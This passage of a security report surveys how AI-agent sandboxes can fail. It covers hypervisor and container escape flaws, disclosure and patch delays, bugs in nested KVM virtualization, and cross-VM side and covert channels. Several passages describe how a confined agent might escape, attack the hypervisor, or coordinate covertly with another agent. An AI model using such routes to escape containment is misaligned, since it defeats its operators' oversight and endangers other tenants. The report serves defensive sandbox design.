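| 2009 | VMware desktop and server products | Simulated display | VMware and Kostya Kortchinsky | None reported, but sold in a testing tool |
| 2011 | KVM with QEMU | Simulated chipset | Nelson Elhage | None reported |
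| 2015 | QEMU, KVM, Xen, VirtualBox | Simulated floppy controller | Jason Geffner, CrowdStrike | None known at disclosure |
| 2018 | VMware ESXi | Simulated network card, then process sandbox | Zhao and colleagues | None reported |
| 2025 | VMware ESXi | Message channel, file sharing, host kernel | Microsoft | Yes, before the fix |
| April 2026 | Firecracker | Optional device connection | Anthropic | None reported |
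| June 2026 | KVM on Arm | Simulated interrupt controller | Hyunwoo Kim | None reported, but a demonstration is public |

### What a shared kernel adds

Containers are exposed to many more flaws than virtual machines are, because a bug that gives a program control of the shared kernel may also let it escape.

Copy Fail, which the security company Theori disclosed in April 2026, was such an error. Linux's developers introduced it in 2017 when they changed the interface that programs use to access the kernel's encryption code. *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail* (Srnka, 2026) explains that the error let an ordinary program alter the kernel's in-memory copies of files. All the containers on a machine share those copies, so a program in one customer's container could affect every other customer on the host. The attack was hard to investigate because the files on disk did not change.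 Theori's demonstration worked reliably on nearly every Linux system released since 2017.

Srnka is head of engineering at E2B, which sells sandboxes based on microVMs and so benefits from the comparison with containers, but the argument is sound. Each E2B sandbox has its own kernel with its own copies of files, so an agent that used Copy Fail there would gain control of its guest but still need a flaw in Firecracker or KVM to reach the host. E2B had also left the affected encryption interface out of its guest kernels because agents had no use for it.

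The tools that set up containers are another source of escapes. They run on the host with high privileges and process container images, the packages of files from which containers start. An attacker may have written one of these images. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) lists a flaw in runc, a program that Docker and many other systems use to start containers. A malicious image could make runc write to the host's files. In July 2025, NVIDIA fixed a more serious flaw in the toolkit that gives containers access to its graphics processors. A malicious image could use that flaw to take over the host. Kernel updates don't fix such flaws, because the kernel is working as designed.

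### Old code and repeated failures

Several of these flaws were old. VENOM went unnoticed for eleven years and Copy Fail for nine, even though the affected code was public and many people had reason to read it. Years of use are weak evidence that a component is safe. Newer code is not clearly safer, since ITScape affected kernels from April 2024 onwards and the Firecracker flaw was in a feature that only recent versions had.

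Features that few guests need are another recurring source of escapes. An AI agent that edits code has no use for a floppy drive, and probably none for a 3D display or for dragging files between windows. Removing the code for these features takes little work compared with adding a second hypervisor, and it removes flaws that nobody has found yet. It doesn't help with parts that every guest needs, such as a network card and a disk.

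The same components also fail repeatedly, so a component with a history of escapes is a reasonable place to expect another. The record includes flaws in VMware's file sharing from 2007, 2008 and 2025. In July 2025, four months after the advisory on the exploited flaws, Broadcom disclosed further flaws in the message channel and in the network card that Zhao and colleagues had attacked. A researcher had found the network card flaw for a hacking contest.

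Known breakouts may cluster in add-ons partly because researchers look there first. Insinuator advises anyone researching breakouts to start with the additional interfaces. Researchers who follow that advice will find more flaws in add-ons than in the core even if the core is no better. ITScape at least shows that the core has such flaws too.

Most of these flaws require the attacker to have administrator rights inside the guest. That is an obstacle for an intruder who has only stolen an ordinary user's password, but coding agents often have those rights from the start.

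### How long repairs take

An operator is exposed from when someone other than the defenders finds a flaw until the operator installs a fix. The public record covers only parts of that period, and those parts vary widely.

VMware fixed the first shared-folder flaw in 38 days or less, but took five months to fix the second. Core Security reported the second flaw on 16 October 2007 and planned to publish on 5 November. VMware promised a fix for December, then for January, then for some time in the first quarter. After these delays, Core published on 25 February 2008, with a working demonstration. VMware released its advisory and fixes on 18 March. In the three weeks between, customers could protect themselves by turning off shared folders.

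Open-source projects can be faster but have more people to coordinate. CrowdStrike had to report VENOM first to QEMU's developers, then to the makers of the other hypervisors, and then to the companies that build products on them. According to a reply to Geffner's *VENOM* (2015), an announcement on a security mailing list, Linux distributors heard of the flaw on 30 April, 13 days before the public did. Kim reported Zapscape, a later KVM flaw, on 11 July 2026. It was repaired on 21 July and publicly announced on 6 August (The Hacker News, 2026). Linux's developers work in the open, so anyone able to recognise a security fix had 16 days to study it before most operators heard of the problem.

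Installing the fixes can take the longest. Three days after Broadcom's advisory, about 37,000 ESXi servers were still vulnerable to the most severe of the three flaws, according to SOCRadar's *VMware Security Alert* (2025). In January 2026 the law firm Mishcon de Reya cited a count of roughly 30,000 internet-reachable servers that could be vulnerable to it. If the counts are comparable, owners had dealt with only about a fifth of the servers in ten months, although they knew that attackers were using the flaw. Some owners may have been unable to act, because versions that VMware no longer supports have no fix, according to Huntress.

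A newer delay arises before any fix exists. In Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, the company and selected organisations use its models to find flaws in widely used software. The company's dashboard for open-source projects gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
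| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

A row is not necessarily a subset of the one above it. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without outside review, and warns that these may include false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspicion that a model produced, so the 38,000 candidates should not be counted as known flaws.

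Maintainers have still not fixed most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the figures from 22 May, when they had fixed 97 of 1,596, or 6%. Five months later they had fixed about 12%, but the number of unfixed reports had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Anthropic has also confirmed many flaws that it has not reported, because there are too few people to do the work.

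VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, is unimpressed. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixes, using the public ledger of individual findings instead of the dashboard's totals. A stronger criticism is that some of the reports are wrong. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. But even if half of Anthropic's reports were wrong, maintainers would have fixed only about a quarter of the real flaws.

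Garrity also takes a sharp rise in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. If so, operators could not expect a secret flaw to stay secret for long. But Anthropic's glossary defines a "duplicate" as a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own, so the rise is poor evidence of rediscovery by others.

Few of the published Glasswing findings concern sandboxes. Hypervisor makers may handle reported flaws better than the volunteers who maintain much open-source software, and Broadcom itself now uses AI models to analyze VMware's code. Still, installing patches promptly doesn't protect against a flaw that has been reported but not yet fixed, and an agent might find the same flaw independently.

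### What disclosure leaves out

The record contains only flaws that someone found and chose to make public. If Huntress is right about the ESXi toolkit, its developers kept a working escape to themselves for more than a year. No public source can show how many similar toolkits exist. Even some repaired flaws are missing because, as Anthropic notes, maintainers sometimes release a fix without an advisory.

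This makes comparisons between products unreliable. Chandramouli, Singhal and colleagues (2019), in *A Methodology for Enabling Forensic Analysis Using Hypervisor Vulnerabilities Data*, searched the US government's database of flaws and found 83 for Xen and 20 for KVM in 2016 and 2017. Their keyword search may have undercounted KVM's flaws, because QEMU simulates many of KVM's devices and a flaw that affects KVM users may be listed only under QEMU's name. The counts also include many flaws that don't allow an escape. And a project that searches thoroughly for its own flaws and publishes them all will look worse than one that does neither.

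A hypervisor with no known breakouts may still be vulnerable to one. When Insinuator compiled its list, Hyper-V was the only major hypervisor without a known breakout, and the author suggested that Microsoft's experience in hardening operating systems might explain it. In 2017 and 2019, Microsoft fixed several flaws that could let a guest run code on a Hyper-V host.

Outsiders know least about the systems that hold the most valuable data. Zhao and colleagues complain that researchers can't see the internals of commercial hypervisors and must reconstruct them from the compiled program. Large cloud companies also run modified hypervisors on hardware they designed themselves. In its bulletin on the Firecracker flaw, AWS said that no AWS service was affected but didn't explain why. The statement may well be true, since the faulty feature was optional, but customers can't check it.

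The largest omission from the public record is failed attempts. Advisories record only successes, so we can't use them to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. For that, we would need to know how many people tried to escape, for how long and with what skill. Nine recorded successes would be reassuring if a million capable attackers had tried, but alarming if only a hundred had.

### Why so few known attacks?

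People who think the danger is exaggerated can point out that real attackers rarely seem to use escapes. Only one row of the table describes an attack. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 flaws in software of all kinds, and found that attackers had used just 2 of them. Cloud companies have rented VMs to strangers for about two decades, and anyone with a credit card can get the access that most of the flaws in the table require. If escapes were easy, one would expect more signs of them.

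This is good evidence that escapes have been difficult or expensive, but weaker evidence that none took place. Kaspersky's *Three VMware vulnerabilities* notes that neither Broadcom nor Microsoft named the attacker or the victim in the attacks behind the March 2025 advisory, and SecurityWeek reports that Broadcom gave no details about them. Without the advisory, the public would not have known about the attacks.

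Attackers also avoid escapes because they usually have easier options, and for most criminals a stolen password is enough. Huntress believes the December 2025 intruders got in through a compromised remote-access system, and they had an administrator's account before they attacked the hypervisor. An agent in a well-configured sandbox, with no useful passwords and no open network connection, doesn't have those options, so if it tries to get out, the hypervisor may be its easiest target.

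Escapes are also becoming easier to develop. Until recently, attacking a hypervisor took a specialist weeks or months, and specialists had little reason to spend that long on an ordinary company's VM. AI models can now find some hypervisor flaws, including the one in Firecracker, so the scarcity of specialists protects operators less than it did.

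## Flaws in nested virtualization

Every VM escape described so far crossed one boundary, between a guest and its host. Nesting adds another boundary, but it also requires extra code in the host's hypervisor, L0. Researchers have repeatedly found mistakes in this code that let a guest crash the host or read and change the host's memory.

### How L0 imitates a processor

Most servers have Intel or AMD processors, whose built-in support for virtual machines allows only one real hypervisor, L0. To let a guest act as a hypervisor too, L0 has to imitate that support in software. *The Turtles Project* (Ben-Yehuda, Day and colleagues, 2010) describes how a team at IBM did this efficiently for Intel processors. The team built its design into KVM and tested it with unmodified copies of KVM and VMware Server as the inner hypervisor, L1.

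IBM's mainframe processors support several levels of virtualization, so each hypervisor deals with the guests directly above it. On Intel and AMD processors, every exit from a guest at any depth goes to L0, the outermost hypervisor, which either handles the event or passes it on. Nesting itself doesn't require L0 to do this extra work, which results from how Intel and AMD processors work.

To start a guest, a hypervisor fills in a control structure. This is a block of memory that gives the guest's register contents, the location of its memory tables and the events that should cause an exit. When L1 fills one in for its own guest, L2, the processor can't use it, because the addresses in it are not real ones. L0 therefore works with three structures:

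- the one it uses to run L1
- the one L1 wrote for L2, which the processor never loads
- a third, which L0 assembles from the other two and uses to run L2

The processor therefore runs both L1 and L2 as guests of L0. L0 can copy some fields of L1's structure unchanged, but it must combine others with its own. For example, if L1's structure specifies an exit on some event and L0's does not, the merged structure must still cause that exit so that L0 can pass the event to L1.

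L0 must also treat L1's structure as hostile input. *NecoFuzz* (Ishii, Fukai and Shinagawa, 2025) explains that L0 must repeat all the checks the processor would make and prevent L1 from giving L2 access to L0's memory. The rules are hard to reproduce because Intel's manual describes them in many pages of ordinary prose, some are undocumented, and the processor occasionally corrects an invalid value without reporting it.

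### One address, three tables

L0 has to do similar merging for memory. A program's kernel keeps a table that translates the program's addresses into what the kernel treats as physical memory, one page (a small fixed-size block) at a time. Inside a VM, that physical memory is simulated, so the hypervisor keeps a second table that maps it to real memory, and a program in L2 needs a third.

Suppose such a program reads something on its page 5, with page numbers made up for the example:

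| Whose table | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| L2's kernel | the program's page 5 | L2's page 20 |
| L1 | L2's page 20 | L1's page 70 |
| L0 | L1's page 70 | real page 900 |

The Turtles team's processors could follow at most two tables in a row. L0 therefore merges the last two in advance, so a single entry leads from L2's page 20 to real page 900. The processor then needs only the table of L2's kernel and the merged table. Ben-Yehuda and colleagues call this multi-dimensional paging, and report that simpler methods made some useful workloads at least three times slower.

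The merged entry is correct only while both entries it combines stay the same. If L1 takes the page back from L2, or L0 frees real page 900 for another use, L0 has to find and remove every merged entry that depends on the old arrangement. If it misses one, the guest can still reach page 900 after the host's kernel has reused it, perhaps for another customer's data or for one of the kernel's own tables. The guest's access doesn't cause an exit, so no software can stop it.

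A table that a hypervisor builds this way is called a shadow page table. Hypervisors once needed shadow tables for every guest because processors could not translate guests' addresses themselves. Newer processors can, but the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* explains that nesting still makes KVM use its shadow-table code on hosts with newer hardware. Without nesting, most guests on such a host could not reach this old and complicated code.

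### How exits multiply

Common workloads in the Turtles design ran within 6–8% of their speed in an ordinary VM. This took considerable engineering, because a single event in L2 can cause many exits. The first exit takes the processor from L2 to L0, which passes the event to L1. To handle it, L1 issues special instructions to read or change L2's state and then to resume L2. Only L0 can execute these instructions, so each one can cause another exit.

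If L1 uses ten such instructions and then the one that resumes L2, the event requires twelve exits to L0 instead of one. With a third level of nesting, each of those twelve would require twelve, for a total of 144. Ten is only an illustrative number, and software shortcuts and newer hardware reduce the number of exits. Still, Ishii and colleagues avoided a third level in their experiments because it "remains too slow and unstable in practice". Popek and Goldberg's model, in which only memory limits the depth of nesting, omits these extra exits.

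More exits make a guest slower, but they don't necessarily make the host less secure, since L0 may be running the same code each time. Security depends more on how many different kinds of requests L0 has to handle correctly, and nesting adds many more kinds.

Shortcuts taken for speed can also change what the layers do. The Turtles Project reports its best results for disks and network cards when L2 has direct access to a physical device, bypassing the device code of the hypervisors in between. An operator who expects L1 to inspect everything its guest sends could not use this shortcut.

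### Testing the extra code

Engineers often look for flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. Most fuzzers for hypervisors test simulated devices, so they never reach the nesting code. Fuzzing that code is difficult because each input is an entire virtual machine, described by several kilobytes of interdependent settings. L0 immediately rejects almost any random combination. NecoFuzz gets inputs past the first checks by starting from valid settings and making some of them invalid.

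On Linux 6.5, NecoFuzz ran 84.7% of KVM's nesting code for Intel processors and 74.2% of the code for AMD. Syzkaller, an existing fuzzer for operating system kernels, ran only about 7% of the AMD code, which may help explain why serious flaws lasted so long in a part of KVM that cloud companies depend on.

Ishii and colleagues found six new flaws in KVM, Xen and VirtualBox. The developers confirmed all six and had fixed four by publication. But a fuzzer can run code without triggering a flaw in it. Linux 6.5 also contained three flaws that other researchers disclosed in 2026, all of which could threaten the host.

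### A change that made a mistake dangerous

In 2021, Felix Wilhelm of Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, published an escape through KVM's nesting code for AMD processors. As far as Wilhelm knew, it was the first public account of a KVM escape that did not depend on a flaw in QEMU or a similar program. The flaw, CVE-2021-29657, was a race condition that let L1 change its control structure after KVM checked it but before KVM used it, which led to a use-after-free.

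Wilhelm gained full control of the host, although developing the attack took several weeks. The danger in practice was small because most operators were not yet running the affected versions. The mistake had become exploitable only about five months earlier, when developers changed how KVM allocates memory for nested guests. Linux's developers fixed it at the end of March 2021.

Wilhelm had chosen the AMD code partly because flaws had already been found in the Intel version. KVM enabled nesting by default on both kinds of processor, so any guest could reach this code unless the administrator or the program running the VM had turned the feature off.

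### Januscape: sixteen years in the shadow code

Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) was a use-after-free bug in KVM's shadow-table code for Intel and AMD processors. Cozystack's *Security Advisory* (2026), written for operators of a platform that runs VMs on clusters, dates the flaw to 2010, the year the Turtles paper was published.

The public advisories establish that an attacker inside a guest can use CVE-2026-53359 to crash the host, but they support full control of the host only as a credible possibility. In a notice for Ubuntu Linux users, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, Arnold (2026) states that the published demonstration crashed a host from inside a guest, and adds that some reports claimed a full exploit existed. Red Hat's Linux advisory, *CVE-2026-53359*, treats running code on the host as possible. Cozystack refers to a "working exploit", which could simply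 mean the crash. A crash is serious enough on a shared server, because it stops every customer's VM. University of Wisconsin's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known use in real attacks.

Stable versions of Linux with a fix came out on 4 July 2026, two days before the flaw became public. But most operators don't install those versions directly and have to wait for their Linux distribution to release the fix. On 11 July, Ubuntu still listed the fix as pending for all seven affected releases, the oldest from 2014.

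In the meantime, Red Hat and Ubuntu both advised turning nesting off. This removed the danger, but Arnold's instructions begin with stopping every VM on the host, and according to the notice, losing nesting might disrupt legitimate work. Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) reports that some operators could not turn nesting off at all. Once a repaired kernel was available, Cozystack told users to install it and turn nesting back on.

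### Zapscape: a full escape under emulation

Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561), made public in August 2026, was another use-after-free in the shadow-table code. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64561 kernel* (2026) reproduces the kernel developers' description, which dates the underlying mistake to 2008. The mistake did little harm until 2020, when KVM began to rely on a rule about its lists of memory pages that it could break.

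The demonstration went further than the one for Januscape. According to a comment on Red Hat's bug report, it started in a guest and created a file on the host with administrator rights. It ran under software emulation rather than on a real cloud server, and the researcher said it was not yet ready for use against a cloud. The Hacker News reports that an attack requires control of the kernel in L1 and a host that lets untrusted guests use nesting.

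The main remedy was a kernel update. VirtFusion's *Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561)* also advises turning off nested virtualization where it isn't needed, since current kernels enable it by default on Intel and AMD processors.

### A flaw created by a security fix

Oren Yomtov of Terra Security rented an ordinary VM from the cloud company DigitalOcean to test a flaw in Linux KVM. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that Yomtov could read about 127 gigabytes of the host's memory from inside the VM. On a shared server, that memory can include other customers' VMs. Terra tested writing only on its own server, where the guest changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory. The ability to read and write a host's memory amounts to control of the host, though Terra did not take over a cloud server.

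The flaw affected only AMD hosts with nesting enabled. When one kind of reset stopped L2, KVM failed to restore the pointer to L1's memory table. The old pointer referred to a page the kernel had already freed, so this was also a use-after-free.

Developers had introduced the mistake in 2022 while fixing another use-after-free in the nesting code, CVE-2022-3344. A one-line patch for that flaw, which the KVM developer Sean Christopherson reviewed on the kernel's mailing list, moved the reset code back to L1's control structure but left out the pointer. Nobody reported the omission for almost four years.

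KVM's maintainers merged a fix on 2 November 2026, 16 days before Terra published its findings. DigitalOcean patched its hosts while they were running, so its customers did not have to act. Operators with their own AMD hosts had to update the kernel or turn nesting off. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* found that Debian, another Linux distribution, still had no fix in its stable releases on 21 November. There were no reports of attacks, but also no guidance on how to detect past ones.

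In September 2026, Hyunwoo Kim, the researcher behind ITScape and Zapscape, disclosed a related flaw, CVE-2026-89775, in KVM's code for Arm processors. The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) explains that KVM could skip removing outdated memory translations, so a guest kept access to a page the host had freed. Kim says a guest could use this to take over the host, but nobody has published a demonstration. Far fewer hosts were exposed, because nesting on Arm is experimental and off by default.

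| Flaw | How it became dangerous | Processors | Strongest public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-29657 | Change to memory allocation, 2020 | AMD | Full control of a host |
| Januscape | Present since 2010 | Intel, AMD | Host crash, with reports of more |
| Zapscape | Mistake from 2008, harmful since 2020 | Intel, AMD | Full control under emulation |
| CVE-2026-89775 | Present in recent kernels only | Arm | None published |
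| CVE-2026-99312 | Security fix, 2022 | AMD | Host memory read in a cloud and written on a test server |

Three of these mistakes became dangerous because of later changes, one of which was itself a security fix. A thorough review of the nesting code would therefore go out of date as developers kept changing KVM. In all five flaws, L0 loses track of memory it had set aside or mapped for a guest. The three-table example requires this kind of bookkeeping, and L0 has to get it right every time either hypervisor changes something.

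### Ratings that played down an escape

Administrators often use severity ratings to decide what to patch first, but the ratings for these flaws were inconsistent. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64561* describes Zapscape as a cause of instability or denial of service, although its preliminary score of 7.0 out of 10 allows for more serious effects. MITRE's *CVE-2026-64561*, the entry in the public catalogue, states that the flaw crosses the boundary between guest and host. The commenter who reported the full demonstration asked Red Hat to reconsider.

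The November flaw caused a similar disagreement. The kernel's own security team scored it 8.8, with a high impact on confidentiality and integrity. According to The Hacker News, Red Hat gave it a preliminary score of 5.6, assuming that an attacker could only disrupt service. A day later, KBY Technologies described a preliminary Red Hat rating much closer to the kernel team's, so Red Hat may have revised its score. KBY Technologies argues that a low score for this flaw reflects how few machines it affects, not how badly it affects them. The number of affected machines is irrelevant to an operator who runs agents on AMD hosts with nesting enabled.

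### What nesting does to the outer layer

Nesting lets people put another layer inside a VM, but it can expose the layer underneath to attack. As a stopgap for Januscape, administrators had to disable nesting to protect that lower layer. Many of the cloud companies that Terra surveyed were safe from the November flaw because they had never enabled nesting on their AMD hosts.

Flaws in nested virtualization also put people who don't use it at risk. Arnold warns that customers of a cloud that allows nesting could lose their VMs to another tenant. A company that runs its agents in ordinary VMs on such a host is at risk from other tenants' use of the nesting code.

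These escapes have a public name or a detailed public account. KVM's developers also regularly fix lesser mistakes of the same kind, in which programmers confused the levels. In Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43133*, KVM used the wrong control structure when L2 saved or loaded part of its state. In Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46071*, KVM copied data that didn't belong into L1's structure for L2. Red Hat expects these bugs to corrupt state or cause instability, and doesn't mention an escape.

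The record of known flaws supports the claim that nesting adds exploitable code to L0, but it doesn't show how much more likely nesting makes an escape. Five of the six serious flaws this report has described in KVM's own kernel code depended on nesting, while the sixth, ITScape, is described without that condition. As with flaws in add-ons, though, the proportion partly reflects where people look. Wilhelm went to the nesting code expecting complex mistakes, and Kim alone disclosed at least two of the five.

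### When an inner VM still helps

The case for nesting is that code in L2 must usually take over L1 before it can attack the host through flaws like these. The advisories for Januscape and Zapscape describe an attacker who already has administrator rights or control of the kernel in L1. An agent with full rights inside L2 controls only L2's kernel, so it would first need a separate flaw to get into L1, perhaps in the program that simulates L2's devices.

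The protection is not absolute, because L2 runs on the real processor under L0's control, and L0 handles some of L2's exits without involving L1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-63941*, an advisory about Arm processors, describes a mistake that could give an L2 guest access to a processor setting that should have been off limits. The likely harm was a leak of information, not an escape.

The usefulness of the inner VM depends mainly on who controls L1. If a company rents a VM, runs Firecracker inside it and puts each agent in its own microVM, the company's software controls L1 and every agent starts in L2. An agent then has to escape once before it can attack the nesting code. Alternatively, the agent might run in L1 and start VMs for its sub-agents. If it has administrator rights there, as coding agents often do, it can send L0 any control structures it likes from the start.

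An operator who controls L1 can reduce the risk further by turning off nesting there. Linux enables nesting by default, so L1 may otherwise offer it to L2 without anyone having chosen to. If L0 and L1 run similar versions of KVM, they have similar flaws, and there is no reason to give L2 access to L1's copy of the nesting code unless agents need a third level.

Arnold explains that an ordinary container lacks the permissions to start VMs with KVM, but that a container with extra privileges may have them and should not be considered safe. An operator might grant those permissions so that an agent can run a phone emulator or a microVM for a sub-agent. The new VM runs directly on the host's KVM, although it looks like an inner layer, and the agent that created it controls everything inside. If the host has nesting enabled, the agent could reach the same code that Januscape exposed, without first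 escaping from a VM.

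## Laboratory measurements of information leaking between virtual machines

The escapes described so far depended on software mistakes. Guests also share a processor, and secrets can leak through it even when the hypervisor's code works as intended. Researchers have measured such leaks for more than fifteen years. In 2025, two teams used them to steal encryption keys from systems with the usual defences, and one of those systems was on Google's public cloud.

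### How guests affect each other

A processor keeps recently used data in caches, small memories that are much faster than main memory. When two guests share a cache, one guest's data can push out the other's because space is limited. The second guest then waits slightly longer the next time it needs that data. By timing its own reads, it can infer which parts of the cache the first guest has been using. If the first guest's program reads different parts of memory depending on a secret, the delays reveal something about the secret, even though neither guest has accessed the other's memory or sent it a message. The connection to main memory leaks information in a similar way, since heavy use by one guest slows down the others.

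Branch predictors cause a different problem. A program's next step often depends on a result that isn't ready yet, so the processor predicts the step from what happened before and works ahead, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it loaded stays in the cache, where timing can reveal it. Programs that take turns on a core (one of the processor's independent units) may share its predictor, so a guest can influence what the processor does speculatively while running the hypervisor. Attacks that exploit wrong predictions are called Spectre attacks, after the first ones, published in 2018.

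All of these can serve as side channels or covert channels, but covert channels are much faster. In a side-channel attack the victim doesn't cooperate, so the attacker has to find the secret and pick it out of the noise. In a covert channel the sender can choose a clear signal, repeat it and add error correction. In *Hello from the Other Side* (2017), Maurice, Weber and colleagues sent more than 45 kilobytes per second through the cache between two VMs on Amazon's cloud, over a thousand times faster than either of the 2025 thefts. Two agents could coordinate with far less bandwidth, though it would usually be easier to use a service they are both allowed to access.

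### From finding a neighbour to reading its data

An attacker needs a VM on the victim's physical machine to steal data this way. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) showed that renting a few dollars' worth of VMs on Amazon's cloud gave an attacker about a 40% chance of sharing a machine with a chosen target. The attacker could then learn only coarse information, such as how busy the neighbouring VM was. When an operator runs many agents on one host, an agent that attacks another can skip this step because they already share a machine.

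Foreshadow, a flaw published in 2018, exposed the data itself. Intel calls it L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), after the level-one (L1) cache, the small cache closest to each core. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues explain in *Rain* that a guest on an affected Intel processor could read whatever was in that cache, even if it belonged to the host or another guest. In 2019 researchers published another group of Intel flaws that leaked data from inside a core.

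Newer processors fix L1TF in hardware. On older ones, a complete fix would have meant turning off the processor's own translation of guests' addresses, which would have been far too slow. Cloud companies instead combined two faster measures. They flushed the L1 cache before letting a guest run, so that the cache held no data left over from anyone else. Because hyperthreading lets one core run two programs at once, they also adopted core scheduling, which allows only mutually trusted programs to share a core at the same time.

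This left one gap, because the hypervisor still runs on the same cores as the guests. Linux's developers knew about the gap but doubted anyone could exploit it in practice.

### VMScape

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack that uses the branch predictor to leak the host's data to a guest. It worked against unmodified KVM and QEMU with default settings. According to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, a guest on an AMD Zen 4 processor read the QEMU process's memory at 32 bytes per second, and finding and leaking a disk-encryption key took 1,092 seconds, or about 18 minutes. Root (2025), in *Virtual-machine escape*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, reports that the readings were nearly 100% reliable.

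Linux already had defences against this type of attack, but applied them when a core switched between processes. *VMSCAPE*, the Linux kernel's documentation of the flaw, points out that QEMU can start running after a VM exit without such a switch. When it does, the predictor still reflects what the guest did.

The flaw affects all five generations of AMD's Zen processors. Among Intel's processors, Root names only the Coffee Lake generation from 2017 as vulnerable to the published attack, but the kernel's list of affected processors also includes much newer models. Xen was not affected, even on the same processors. In *CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape*, a post to a security mailing list, Solar Designer (2025) quotes Olivier Lambert's explanation that Xen passes on device requests indirectly, so the code that simulates devices is much less likely to run on the guest's core. Hypervisors can thus differ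 in their exposure to the same hardware flaw, which is a modest argument for using a variety of them.

The measurements are for the QEMU process, which normally can't access other guests' memory, so VMScape didn't read a neighbouring VM's data directly. Root argues that an attacker can use stolen keys to reach neighbouring VMs, but that depends on what else the keys give access to.

The fix flushes the branch predictor before QEMU runs on a core that a guest has just used. In *VMSCAPE optimization for BHI variant*, Gupta (2025), an engineer at Intel, measured the slowdown on a recent Intel server processor by timing network transfers between a guest and its host. The transfer rate fell by 12.5% in the worst of 21 tests, and by less than 5% or not at all in 17 of them. The losses were smaller when the host's kernel handled the network traffic, presumably because QEMU then had less to do. Gupta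 proposed clearing only the record of recent branches on newer Intel processors, which reduced the worst loss to 3.8%.

### Old flaws on a public cloud

Hertogh and colleagues, most of them at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, targeted the gap that Linux's developers had doubted was exploitable. Their attack, L1TF Reloaded, combines the flaw from 2018 with a common pattern in hypervisor code. Before reading an item from a list, a program checks that the item exists, but the processor may read ahead before the check is complete and load data from outside the list. Engineers considered this harmless by itself because the program never receives the data. But the data reaches the L1 cache, and on an older Intel processor a guest running on the same core could read it there.

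The team tested the attack on its own server and on machines rented from Google Cloud and AWS, all with Intel Skylake processors. With both companies' permission, it rented whole machines so that no other customer's data was at risk. The companies confirmed that their shared machines use the same hardware and software. The attacker's VM had no inside information about the host. It targeted the private key of an ordinary web server in another VM. A thief with that key could impersonate the website.

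On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 runs recovered the whole key, in 14.2 hours on average. The times varied widely because the slowest step could take from half an hour to three days. The team then added VMs that kept the caches, disk and network busy, as other VMs on a shared machine might. All ten runs still succeeded, averaging 15.2 hours.

The attack read about one byte of memory per second. At that speed, roughly 95% of bytes were correct on AWS but only half on Google Cloud, which had an unpublished defence. Even so, the key leaked only on Google Cloud. On AWS, the attacker could read some of the hypervisor's own data but nothing from other guests, because AWS keeps guests' memory out of the hypervisor's normal reach. VUSec, the Amsterdam group behind the work, concluded in its disclosure report that the flaw put Google's customers at direct risk but not Amazon's.

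The team reported the attack in May 2025 and wrote a patch for the KVM code it had exploited. Linux's developers accepted the patch, and both companies installed it. The protection may not last, because the same code pattern is extremely common. Google had tried to remove every instance from KVM in 2020 and missed this one. Google also deployed address space isolation, which keeps sensitive data out of the hypervisor's reach most of the time, and paid the team more than $150,000. Hertogh and colleagues say that isolating memory this way slows the system only slightly, although deciding which memory counts as sensitive is difficult.

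Some machines will need software defences for years. By the team's count, 4 of AWS's 10 general-purpose Intel-based VM types and 4 of Google's 20 Intel-based types could run on an affected processor.

Neither company's monitoring noticed the attack during several months of testing, although Google had been watching for some kinds of L1TF attack since 2018. The lack of reported side-channel thefts is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the lack of reported escapes, since escapes sometimes leave files or crashes behind.

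### Disclosures in 2026

In November 2026 Google warned customers about three flaws in AMD's Zen 5 Turin server processors. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that Google had already protected its hosts against leaks between VMs and between a VM and the host. A program inside an unpatched VM might still infer data belonging to another program in that VM or to the guest's kernel. Google rated the issue as medium, and neither company reported any attacks. AMD had previously said that two of the three flaws did not affect Zen 5, so a manufacturer's statement that a processor is unaffected may also need revision.

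LoongLeak, an attack disclosed in August, lets a program in a VM read the host's data from a cache on processors from the Chinese company Loongson. SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) reports that no software fix is feasible, so owners must turn off hyperthreading or replace the hardware.

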